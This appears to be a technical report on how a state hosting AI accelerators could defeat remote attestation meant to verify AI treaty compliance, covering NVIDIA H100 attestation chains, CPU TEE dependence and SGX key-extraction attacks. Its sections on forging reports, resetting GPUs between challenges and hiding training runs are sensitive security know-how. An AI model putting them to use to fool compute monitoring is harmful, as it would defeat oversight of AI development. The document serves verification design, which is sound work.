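# Physical and side-channel attacks on AI accelerator attestation by a state that controls the hardware

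## Remote attestation and the host state as adversary

In remote attestation, a computing device signs a statement of what firmware and software it runs, which a distant party can then check. Companies that rent cloud servers use it to confirm that a server is running their unaltered program before sending it confidential data. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed a more demanding use. If AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run large models, could attest reliably, one state could check remotely that another state's hardware does only what that state declared.

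A commercial owner usually has little reason to attack its own hardware, but under a treaty the owner is the state under suspicion, and it keeps the chips in its own buildings under its own laws. The signed statements are useful only to the extent that the state cannot falsify them.

### How a device attests to its own state

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The device is the attester, and the party that judges its signed statement is the verifier. Chip makers mostly call the statement an attestation report, though Intel calls its version a quote.

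An attestation report consists largely of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code or configuration that the device loaded. The hash is a short, fixed-length string that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different input with the same hash. A verifier that knows the hash of an approved firmware version can therefore recognise that version without seeing the code.

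Devices take these measurements in sequence as they start up. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Many computers record the results in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, gives the rule by which the TPM updates its register at each step:

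new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ joins the two strings end to end. Since nobody can reverse the hash, software that starts later cannot erase the record of what started before it.

A chip's root of trust is its first code and keys, on which every later check depends. No earlier code measures the root of trust, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word about it.

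The attestation key, a secret number inside the device, signs the report. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the verifier also needs to know that the key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program running on an ordinary computer. A certificate chain provides this evidence. The vendor's root key signs a certificate for a lower key, and so on down to the key that signs reports. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) traces the chain for Intel's TDX. A small Intel-signed program generates the attestation key, another Intel program signs the public half of the attestation key with a key derived from the individual processor, and Intel issues the certificate for that processor's key.

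Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that assures that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Possible outsiders include the owner of the infrastructure and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". A confidential VM, as provided by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, puts a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor keeps the virtual machine's data encrypted in the memory chips, decrypts it when it enters the processor and encrypts it again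 when it leaves.

Encryption does not hide side channels, which are by-products of computation, such as running time or power draw, that let an observer infer data they cannot read directly. The Consortium's illustration uses elliptic-curve cryptography, the family of methods behind most attestation signatures. The processor multiplies a point P on a curve by a secret number n. Computing the product is easy, but recovering n from it is intractable. A naive program works through the binary digits of n, doubling a running total for every digit and then adding P if the digit is 1. If n is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the processor performs double-add, double-add, double, double-add. When additions and doublings draw different amounts of power, a recording of the power draw reveals n. In this simplified example, a dummy addition after every 0 removes the difference. Real programs leak data in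 less obvious places, including the processor's caches.

### A declared site with 20,000 accelerators

The host state is the state that has the hardware on its territory and has physical access to it. Suppose it has agreed to use 20,000 accelerators only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. The host state gives the verifier, which might be another state or an inspectorate, hashes of the firmware that every accelerator will run and the weights it will serve. The verifier then relies on signed reports that the firmware and weights still match the declared hashes.

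The case is invented, but its aims match those in the treaty literature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how a state could show that known hardware is not being used in a large training run, and that the model being evaluated has the same code and weights as the deployed model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss reports of how much computation a developer used and on what data.

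One exchange with one accelerator, say number 7,412, would go like this:

1. The verifier generates a long random number and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator puts that number together with its measurements, signs the whole with its attestation key, and returns the report with its certificates.
3. The verifier checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the signature fits the public key, and that the certificates lead up to the vendor's root key, which it already holds.
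4. The verifier compares the hashes in the report with the hashes in the declaration.

The random number prevents the host state from resending an old report. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows only that the device signed after the verifier chose the number. The measurements may date from start-up, weeks earlier, and the device's state can change a moment after signing. ANSSI notes that current TEEs can also add memory pages after launch, and no measurement in the report covers the contents of those pages. A matching hash therefore tells the verifier which code started, but the verifier must inspect that code to learn what it will permit afterwards.

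Software loads the model weights after the chip has started, so a program that the chip has already measured must read them, hash them and put the hash in the attestation report. The verifier can be no more confident in the weights than it is in that program.

The verifier also needs a source for the correct hashes. Unmitigated Risk attributes the modest success of TPMs to the lack of infrastructure for distributing and maintaining the values that a healthy machine should report. A declaration solves part of the problem by fixing the values in advance, but somebody must still examine the firmware behind the hash and satisfy themselves that it restricts the chip to inference.

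Suppose the host state has extracted the attestation key of accelerator 7,412. It can then use any ordinary computer to sign the verifier's random number together with the declared hashes. Every check will pass, even with a new random number each time, whatever the accelerator is doing. Without extracting the key, the host state could also interfere with the measurement so that the genuine key signs a false hash, or forward the verifier's random number to a machine running the declared software and return that machine's answer.

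The forged reports could hide enough training to pass a regulatory threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives 10^25 operations as the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Assume that each of the site's 20,000 accelerators can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the peak rate of an NVIDIA H100, and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that. The site then performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second and passes the threshold in about fifteen days. If only 5,000 of the accelerators train while the other 15,000 actually serve requests, it takes about two months.

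Twenty thousand chips is a modest site compared with leading developers' training clusters, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s. But Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats to spread a prohibited run over several smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each, so a forged report from a mid-sized site could hide part of a much larger run. The host state could also submit a weak model for evaluation and serve a more capable one from the same machines, forging every report to show the weak model's hash.

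### What the host state has that an ordinary attacker lacks

The host state already has the machine, so unlike an outside attacker on a cloud server, it doesn't have to gain access or finish before anyone notices. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but distrust devices that belong to others. In the example, none of the 20,000 devices belongs to the verifier.

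Time matters almost as much as access. The host state can work on an attack for as long as the agreement lasts, and for years beforehand if it anticipated the agreement. It can also request signatures from its own accelerators as often as it likes, which helps with side-channel attacks because combining many recordings may reveal information that noise hides in a single one.

The state can also destroy chips without losing much of its stock. A hundred accelerators are half a percent of the declared total, and the state may own others of the same model that it never declared. Destructive work reveals how the chip stores its keys and where its defences are, and that knowledge also applies to the surviving chips. But missing chips leave a gap in the inventory, which is one reason Ansari lists inconsistencies in a chip registry among the signs that could expose a state's tampering.

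Semiconductor companies already have laboratories with failure-analysis equipment to find out why chips malfunction, and an attacker can use the same equipment. According to Ansari, a state with such a laboratory can realistically remove a chip's packaging and place microscopic probes on its wiring, cut and reconnect circuits with a focused ion beam, or reverse-engineer the entire design.

The host state can also use court orders or informal pressure to enlist the technicians who rack the servers, the guards, and the local firms that assemble and repair the machines, all of whom are subject to its law. ANSSI puts attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers" in the same category as the manufacturer itself, because either may be able to obtain copies of the keys that a chip holds. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the factory process that installs attestation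 keys can forge reports. Outsiders cannot easily rule out such a compromise. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed countermeasures from chip design through fabrication and found that no single technique protects sufficiently.

Whom a host state can legally compel depends on where the accelerator vendor is based. A state that imports its accelerators can compel the data center's operator, but probably not the foreign vendor that signs the certificates. If the vendor is within its jurisdiction, the state may not need to attack the hardware physically, because it could order the vendor to certify a key that no real chip holds. An agreement between two states would have this asymmetry from the start if only one of them had jurisdiction over the vendor.

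The need for secrecy limits a state's efforts to defeat attestation, because the work requires engineers who could disclose it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews among the verification methods likely to be effective.

States have regularly interfered with hardware even when it belonged to someone else. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) is an article from the US National Security Agency's internal newsletter on signals intelligence (SIGINT). It describes how agency staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment in transit, took them to a secret location, installed beacon implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on to the buyer. One device went to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. When the implant called back after several months, the agency discovered that a mobile-phone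 network ran over the same backbone. The agency was soon extracting call records that showed who had spoken to whom and from where. After the practice became public, the chief executive of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, personally complained to President Obama, as Schneier (2015) recounts in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*.

In the Syrian operation, a state opened commercial hardware, altered it and passed it on, and the recipient did not notice for months. A host state working on its own machines has an easier job, because it does not have to intercept a shipment or meet a delivery date. The operation planted a listening device and did not extract a signing key, so it is not evidence that anyone can break an accelerator. Because of this case, an importing state also has an innocent reason to open the accelerators it buys and look for implants,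 which could make signs of tampering harder for a verifier to interpret.

### The premises that commercial designs take for granted

Commercial confidential computing is designed mainly to defend against software, including the operator's own, and against other customers on the same machine, rather than against a state that controls the hardware. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft on continuous attestation, identifies the adversary as a critical difference between embedded devices and the cloud, because attackers of embedded devices often have physical access.

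The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for the operator to reach the data inside, but concedes that nation states may weigh those considerations differently. It excludes attacks that need long-term or invasive access to the hardware, as well as the compromise of a processor during manufacture or when the factory installs its keys. These exclusions considerably narrow its own definition of a TEE, which includes protection against anyone who has physical access.

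What a TEE should withstand is less clear for cheaper physical attacks. The Consortium lists monitoring of the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, among the "basic" attacks that a TEE should withstand. Yet according to Rezabek and colleagues, both Intel and AMD exclude active interference with that bus, even though researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing under $1,000. ANSSI states that hardware vendors exclude both physical attacks and state-level attacks on the supply chain from their security targets. The position is similar for accelerators. Ansari, citing earlier work at RAND, notes that designers built the security features of chips like the H100 for sharing cloud machines among customers, not for protecting the GPU's operation from physical attack.

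Physical security, such as guards and locked doors, fills the gap. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that current deployments rely on trusted cloud providers to house the machines. Rezabek and colleagues explain that this is usually reasonable because a large provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. They therefore treat the data center as a disinterested third party. ANSSI advises customers who cannot make that assumption to switch to a provider they trust or run their own hardware under physical protection.

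A verifier in the 20,000-accelerator case can't rely on the operator's commercial incentives or physical security. The operator is the host state or answers to it, and the state's strategic gain would outweigh any loss of cloud customers. The site's locks keep the verifier out but don't stop the operator from tampering with the hardware.

Hardware designers have treated the owner as an adversary before. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX, a forerunner of TDX, largely for copy protection on desktop computers, where the attacker was the person who had bought the machine. A successful attack would have yielded one media stream or one decryption key, so few owners would have hired a laboratory to attempt it.

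### Tiers of adversary

Policy papers often call a chip "tamper-proof" without saying against whom. Ansari objects to this and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

| Tier | Attacks within reach | What protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Mostly logical: altering firmware where start-up checks are weak, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
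| Well-resourced non-state actors | Physical but selective: power and electromagnetic side channels, voltage disturbances | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Nation-states | Circuit editing, probing, full reverse engineering, and backdoors inserted during design, packaging or manufacture | Tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find |

The divisions are less sharp than they look in a table. If an attack on the memory bus costs less than $1,000, a commercial operator can afford it as easily as a government can, and contracts and reputation restrain the operator more than lack of means does.

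RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) uses a finer scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, matches the same five to levels of protection for AI research secrets. The highest, OC5, corresponds to about a thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on one state-backed operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Both reports concern theft from a defender who controls the building. A host state with OC5 resources would not need to break in, so the scale, if anything, understates its position.

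*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classifies situations, rather than actors, as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. The host state in the example best fits the covert case. It has signed the agreement and wants to appear compliant, so an attack an inspector would discover may be worth little to it. CNAS also notes that commercial versions of these security features typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

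Treaty verification ordinarily has to withstand the top tier of attacker, a state. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification come from well-resourced states, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against them. O'Gara and colleagues also want protection that holds against attackers up to state level. A company that cheats without its government's knowledge is a smaller problem, since that government can send its own inspectors. When the government itself is cheating, nobody on the site has both the access and the motive to report it.

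Ansari considers a backdoor that spreads through an entire production run a more serious threat than laboratory attacks by states, because even a very capable state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. This argument holds for attacks that a laboratory must repeat on every chip. It fails if work on a few sacrificed chips uncovers a model-wide break, a flaw that works on every chip of the same model, because the host state could then exploit it on all 20,000.

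## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and state

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with built-in confidential computing. The feature requires a confidential VM on the server's Intel or AMD CPU, and a program inside that VM requests the GPU's attestation report. The verifier therefore has to trust the CPUs at the declared site as well as the 20,000 accelerators. With eight GPUs and two CPUs per server, a common arrangement, that adds 5,000 CPUs from a second manufacturer.

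NVIDIA's white papers, beginning with *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), describe the design but omit many details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) supplied some of these details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with an H100, then comparing the recordings with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU's firmware is closed-source, so some of their account is inference.

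### From the fuses to the signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA gives every H100 its own key pair. According to Nertney, the company burns the private key into fuses, which are circuit elements that the factory can set only once. It keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key, though a verifier cannot check that it did so.

When the GPU starts, each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. Gu and colleagues give this order, partly from a post by an NVIDIA engineer:

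1. On boards that have one, an external microcontroller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's own read-only code checks the same firmware again.
2. The driver passes the FSP the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The FSP checks the signature and starts it.
3. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies incoming data.

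These checks block firmware that the host state wrote itself, but not necessarily old firmware that NVIDIA signed. The verifier therefore also has to check the firmware version in the report.

The GPU signs attestation reports with an attestation key, not with the key in its fuses. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. According to Nertney, the GPU repeats the derivation at every full reset and the result is deterministic, so the attestation key stays the same until the measured firmware changes.

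This arrangement limits the damage if an attacker steals an attestation key through a flaw in one firmware version, because the key is tied to that version. It offers no protection if the attacker obtains the device key by reading the fuses. With the device key, the host state could certify any attestation key it chose and use it to sign any measurements.

The full chain has five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, and three above them, ending in NVIDIA's root. The verifying program gets the first two from the GPU and the others from the driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

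Outsiders don't know for certain which processor signs the report. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles attestation, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for software attacks, but the difference matters somewhat more for an attacker with a probe, because the signing processor is the one that uses the key.

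### The encrypted session and the protected memory

Even if the GPU is genuine, the host could read or change the traffic between it and the confidential VM, so the driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted session with the GSP. The driver and the GSP use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret over a line that others can read, then derive all further keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 derived keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in bulk.

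To send model weights to the GPU, the VM encrypts them and places them in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices, and decrypts it inside the GPU. The encryption also produces a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends keep a message counter and use it in the encryption, so a recorded message fails the check if the host resends it.

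The decrypted data goes into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Computing circuits working inside the region cannot write outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves. In full confidential mode, the GPU also disables its debugging port, and it disables its performance counters because they could be used as a side channel.

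An H100 stores everything inside the region unencrypted. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips in the same package as the GPU. Nertney explains that NVIDIA regards this memory as secure against common physical tools such as interposers, since an attacker would first have to open the package.

### What the report covers

The attestation report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifying program uses those identifiers to fetch NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes and checks each hash in the report against it. NVIDIA measures only selected settings because a GPU has too much internal state for anyone to maintain reference values for all of it.

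| What the verifier wants to know | Does the GPU's report show it? |
|---|---|
| Whether NVIDIA made the chip | Yes, through the certificates |
| Which firmware and driver versions it runs | Yes |
| Whether confidential mode is on | Yes |
| Which program and model weights it has loaded | No |
| Whether it is training or serving, and how much | No |
| Where the machine is | No |

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA's signed measurements do not cover a machine's physical location, so a verifier could not use them to detect that a challenge had been forwarded to a genuine GPU elsewhere.

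NVIDIA also offers a remote service that does the checking and returns a signed verdict. Nertney mentions local checking for sites without a connection, but warns that the revocation data may be out of date. NVIDIA supplies the correct hashes in both cases, so a verifying state that distrusts the company or the government with jurisdiction over it would need to examine the firmware independently.

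The hypervisor, the host's software that manages virtual machines (VMs), can also switch confidential mode on or off for any GPU by resetting it. The host state could therefore have accelerator 7,412 answer a challenge in confidential mode, reset it, train on it in ordinary mode for a week, and reset it again before the next challenge. Frequent challenges would make this harder. The encrypted session is a better safeguard, because a reset destroys its keys and a program in the VM would detect the break. But the verifier would then rely on that program, and on the CPU that attests to it, for evidence that the GPU had run without interruption.

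### Why a claim about weights depends on the CPU

The GPU handles model weights like any other data that arrives over the encrypted session, and none of the 64 records contains a hash of the weights. The program that hashes them therefore has to run in the confidential VM, and the CPU has to attest to that program.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system of this kind on Intel TDX and an H100. For a single question to a model, it works as follows:

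1. Intel's TDX software measures the VM's image, which includes the measuring program, before the VM starts.
2. The program loads the model into protected memory and hashes it, together with the question and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units the model can process.
3. The GPU computes the answer. The program hashes the answer and obtains the GPU's attestation evidence.
4. The program puts these measurements and the verifier's challenge into a field that Intel reserves for the VM's own data. The CPU authenticates the field along with the measurement of the VM.
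5. Intel's quoting program checks the result and signs it as a quote.

The verifier receives a hash that ordinary software computed, signed with a key that chains to Intel. It has to trust that the CPU is genuine and its keys are secret, that the measured program hashes what it sends to the GPU, and that the GPU in the session is the one in the evidence. If the host state extracts the CPU's attestation key, it can sign a quote for any weights without the GPU's keys.

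The system also handles training and fine-tuning, where the data may be too large to keep in protected memory. The program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order and must hash each one as it is used. An ordinary hash over the sequence would differ for every order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes of the individual records:

dataset hash = h(d₁‖1) · h(d₂‖2) · … · h(dₙ‖n) mod p

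Here dᵢ is the i-th record and p is a very large prime. The product is the same in whatever order the records are read. Each record is hashed with its index, so the host cannot return record 5 when the program requests record 2 without changing the result.

Hashing the model accounts for most of the added time in inference. One attested question to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about 15 gigabytes, took 43 seconds, compared with 15 seconds without measurements. For a session of 50 questions, measurements added only 29 seconds, raising the total from 227 to 256, because the program hashed the model only once. At that rate, a model of one terabyte would need about half an hour of hashing at start-up, which a serving site could easily accept. However, the tests used a single GPU, and the design assumes that the weights fit in its memory. The largest models need many GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues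 leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

They also used Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, to verify that a host in control of the disk, the network and the hypervisor cannot forge or replay a quote undetected. This result assumes that the CPU and GPU hardware behave as specified. The threat model excludes side channels, interposers on the memory bus and the physical swapping of GPUs, and the formal model does not cover a host reassigning a GPU to another VM. A state that controls the hardware has the access needed for all of the excluded physical attacks.

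A sound quote proves only that a certain operation took place. To conclude that the site performs only inference, the verifier also needs a VM image that can run only inference, and evidence that every declared accelerator stays attached to a VM running such an image.

### What NVIDIA intends the design to withstand

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's current threat model. The model covers software attacks, rollback to older software, cryptographic attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", but not "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service.

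Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who can read and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, flash the VBIOS, update the firmware, move a GPU from one VM to another, or pull it out of the server. They exclude opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or its HBM, arguing that the work is difficult and has a high chance of destroying the silicon. This argument is weaker against a host state, which has chips to spare while its engineers learn how to open one safely.

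One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to stop interposers on PCIe and on the server's main memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA's own circuits encrypt the PCIe traffic, but the company relies on Intel and AMD to protect main memory, and both exclude active interference with the memory bus from their threat models. NVIDIA cannot supply a protection that the CPU lacks, so the narrower CPU threat model applies to any claim about weights.

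The GPU has some physical defences despite these exclusions. NVIDIA lists countermeasures against fault injection among the features it added in the two generations before Hopper, but it does not promise that they would stop a well-equipped laboratory from reading the fused key.

### What Gu and colleagues tested

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and two AMD processors, and attached one GPU at a time to a confidential VM. They first tested the firewall by reading the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous, and they asked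 the company to explain them.

They then traced six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

- **Commands to the GSP.** The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable and writable. A host could change which commands the GPU runs, repeats or skips.
- **Memory transfers through the GSP.** Over 4,394 transfers, large ones took visibly longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.
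- **Fault messages.** The host can see when the GPU logs a new memory fault. The researchers rated this a low risk.
- **Shared CPU-GPU memory.** Some queue data for SEC2 is unprotected, although SEC2 checks signatures on the commands themselves.
- **Memory wiping.** SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its signal that it has finished erasing memory travels unprotected and the host could tamper with it.
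- **CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.** The relevant software is closed, and the researchers could only infer how it protects weights and programs in transit.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings gives an attacker an attestation key or a forged report, and the experiments did not include physical attacks on the chip.

For treaty verification, the information leaks matter less than they would to a cloud customer, because the host state usually knows what its own machines are computing. The integrity gaps matter more, because the verifier relies on an approved program in the VM to control the GPU. A host that can reorder or drop that program's commands might make the GPU do something other than what the program requested. Nobody has shown that this could turn an inference server into a training server, and it seems a harder way to cheat than stealing a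 key.

### What changes with Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Large models run on several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips. The H100's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. Blackwell also supports encrypting the PCIe link directly, which would let the GPU use the VM's private memory without bounce buffers. Adoption has been slow because the CPU, firmware and drivers must all support it too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, still found bounce buffers in use on their system.

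In tests by two employees of a confidential-computing company, confidential mode slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent. If these figures hold, a host state could hardly cite performance as a reason to refuse confidential mode at an inference site.

| Generation | CPU-GPU link | GPU-GPU link | GPU memory (HBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Unencrypted in eight-GPU mode | Unencrypted |
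| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not stated in NVIDIA's white paper |
| Vera Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | Unclear |

Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but they took the security claims as given and tested only speed. The encrypted paths they then describe are PCIe, the command channel and NVLink. A verifier should assume that Blackwell's HBM is unencrypted until NVIDIA says otherwise. If it is unencrypted, someone who can reach the memory inside the package might be able to replace the weights without a key after the program in the VM has hashed them.

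Blackwell's B300 version also lets several customers share the switches that connect the GPUs, which the host manages. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the CPU's evidence and the GPU's mode, but cannot yet get signed evidence of the software that configures the switches or of the routes it has programmed. Under a treaty, the host state would control that software.

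Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of its own Vera CPUs. Where those CPUs replace Intel's or AMD's, the evidence about both the weights and the GPU would depend on NVIDIA, which simplifies the chain but leaves no second manufacturer as a check. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that data is encrypted on every bus in the rack, but does not make clear whether that includes the connection to the HBM. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Attesting them together could eventually close the gap in the evidence about the switches.

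### What AMD and Google document

*SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveyed 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that 42 rely on a TEE in the CPU, so NVIDIA's dependence on the CPU is typical. It also found that most of the designs lack some of the support needed to ensure that attestation is correct. Only four designs came from industry: the H100, and frameworks from Intel, AMD and Arm for connecting other devices to a confidential VM.

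AMD's framework, SEV-TIO, mainly specifies the CPU's side of the connection. A device may access a VM's private memory only after the VM has examined and accepted the device's identity and measurements. The device's maker determines how well the device protects its key.

Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* describes confidential NVIDIA GPUs that Google rents out. Each machine must have a single H100 and use Intel TDX. The page does not cover Google's own accelerator, the TPU, so a verifier could not apply its assurances to a site built on TPUs.

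## Attacks from the host's own software: Intel SGX and its successors

The evidence about model weights comes from the server's CPU, so a host state can attack the CPU's TEE instead of the accelerators. The state already controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs using only that control. Intel's SGX, which protects a single program called an enclave, has the longest record of such breaks. They matter for confidential VMs too, because TDX still relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes.

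### How a shared processor leaks

A TEE encrypts its memory, but its code and the host's code run on the same processor and share parts of it, including the caches. These are small, fast memories that hold recently used data in 64-byte lines. Reading a cached line takes less time than fetching it from main memory, so the host can time its own memory accesses to work out which lines the TEE has used, though not what they contain.

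The host also manages memory, usually in pages of 4 kilobytes. In SGX, the host can mark a page as unavailable. When the enclave next touches that page, the processor halts the enclave and reports a page fault to the host. The host notes the page, restores access and lets the enclave continue. Suppose the naive elliptic-curve program described earlier has its code for doubling on one page and its code for adding on another. The host can work out the secret number from the order of the page faults, without any equipment for measuring power.

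Programmers can prevent both kinds of leak by writing code that touches the same memory in the same order whatever the secret is. This helps much less against flaws in speculative execution. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them before checking whether it should. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. On some processors, the discarded instructions could briefly use data that the attacker had no right to read. If they used a secret byte to choose which of 256 cache lines to load, the attacker could identify the loaded line by timing memory reads, and so learn the byte. Repairing such a flaw usually takes new microcode (the vendor's updatable low-level code inside the processor) or new silicon.

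### SGX from Foreshadow to Downfall

An Intel program called the quoting enclave holds SGX's attestation key, and researchers extracted that key several times.

Foreshadow (2018) exploited the way Intel processors handled pages marked as absent. The processor should have stopped at such a page, but it speculatively used whatever the nearest cache held for that address, including decrypted enclave data. The researchers obtained the attestation key and could sign false quotes. Intel's fix emptied that cache whenever the processor left an enclave, and Intel issued new keys. With hyper-threading on, two programs running on the same core could still share the cache, so Intel also began telling verifiers whether a machine had hyper-threading enabled.

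SGAxe (2020) extracted attestation keys from machines that already had Intel's earlier fixes. It collected data from internal buffers as the data left the cache. Intel again responded with new microcode and new keys.

ÆPIC Leak (2022) recovered keys that SGX uses for attestation by reading certain undefined registers of the processor's interrupt controller, which returned leftover data from the caches. The attack did not use speculative execution, and because it did not depend on timing, it produced almost no errors. Intel again had to change the microcode.

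Downfall (2023) exploited an instruction that gathers scattered data from memory. When the processor ran this instruction speculatively, it could expose the contents of internal registers that other programs had used, including programs in enclaves. Intel estimated that its microcode fix slowed some workloads by up to half, so an operator could have a plausible commercial reason to delay the update.

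### The delay before anyone stops trusting a vulnerable machine

A microcode fix for SGX normally reaches a machine through a BIOS update, which the computer's manufacturer has to prepare. *SGX.Fail*, by Genkin and Garman, reports that these updates took between 37 and 329 days to appear after major SGX flaws became public. Owners then had to install them and restart their machines.

Intel's attestation service delays rejecting unpatched machines because immediate rejection would shut out honest owners who had no update to install. ÆPIC Leak became public in August 2022, but enforcement was not due until March or April 2023, so a machine with the publicly known flaw could still pass attestation for seven or eight months.

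Genkin and Garman describe two products that suffered from such leniency. PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition discs, kept its decryption keys in an enclave and accepted machines that Intel's service had marked as out of date. Its maker could hardly expect ordinary customers to update a BIOS. The researchers broke into the enclave and could extract the disc keys.

In the other case, a blockchain called Secret Network put the same master secret in the enclave of every participating computer. The researchers registered a vulnerable computer for less than a dollar and extracted the secret, which could decrypt any transaction on the network. The operators froze new registrations, then readmitted only patched processors of approved types.

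Delays this long would be serious at the declared site with 20,000 accelerators. At the rate assumed earlier, the site could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 37 days and 2.3 × 10^26 in 329 days, roughly 2.6 and 23 times the EU's threshold. A verifier that kept accepting vulnerable CPUs could miss an entire training run. If it rejected them, it would have no usable evidence from the site until the host state installed the update, and the state could truthfully say that its server manufacturer had not yet released one. The agreement would have to specify in advance what happens until then, such as a halt to operations or a visit by inspectors.

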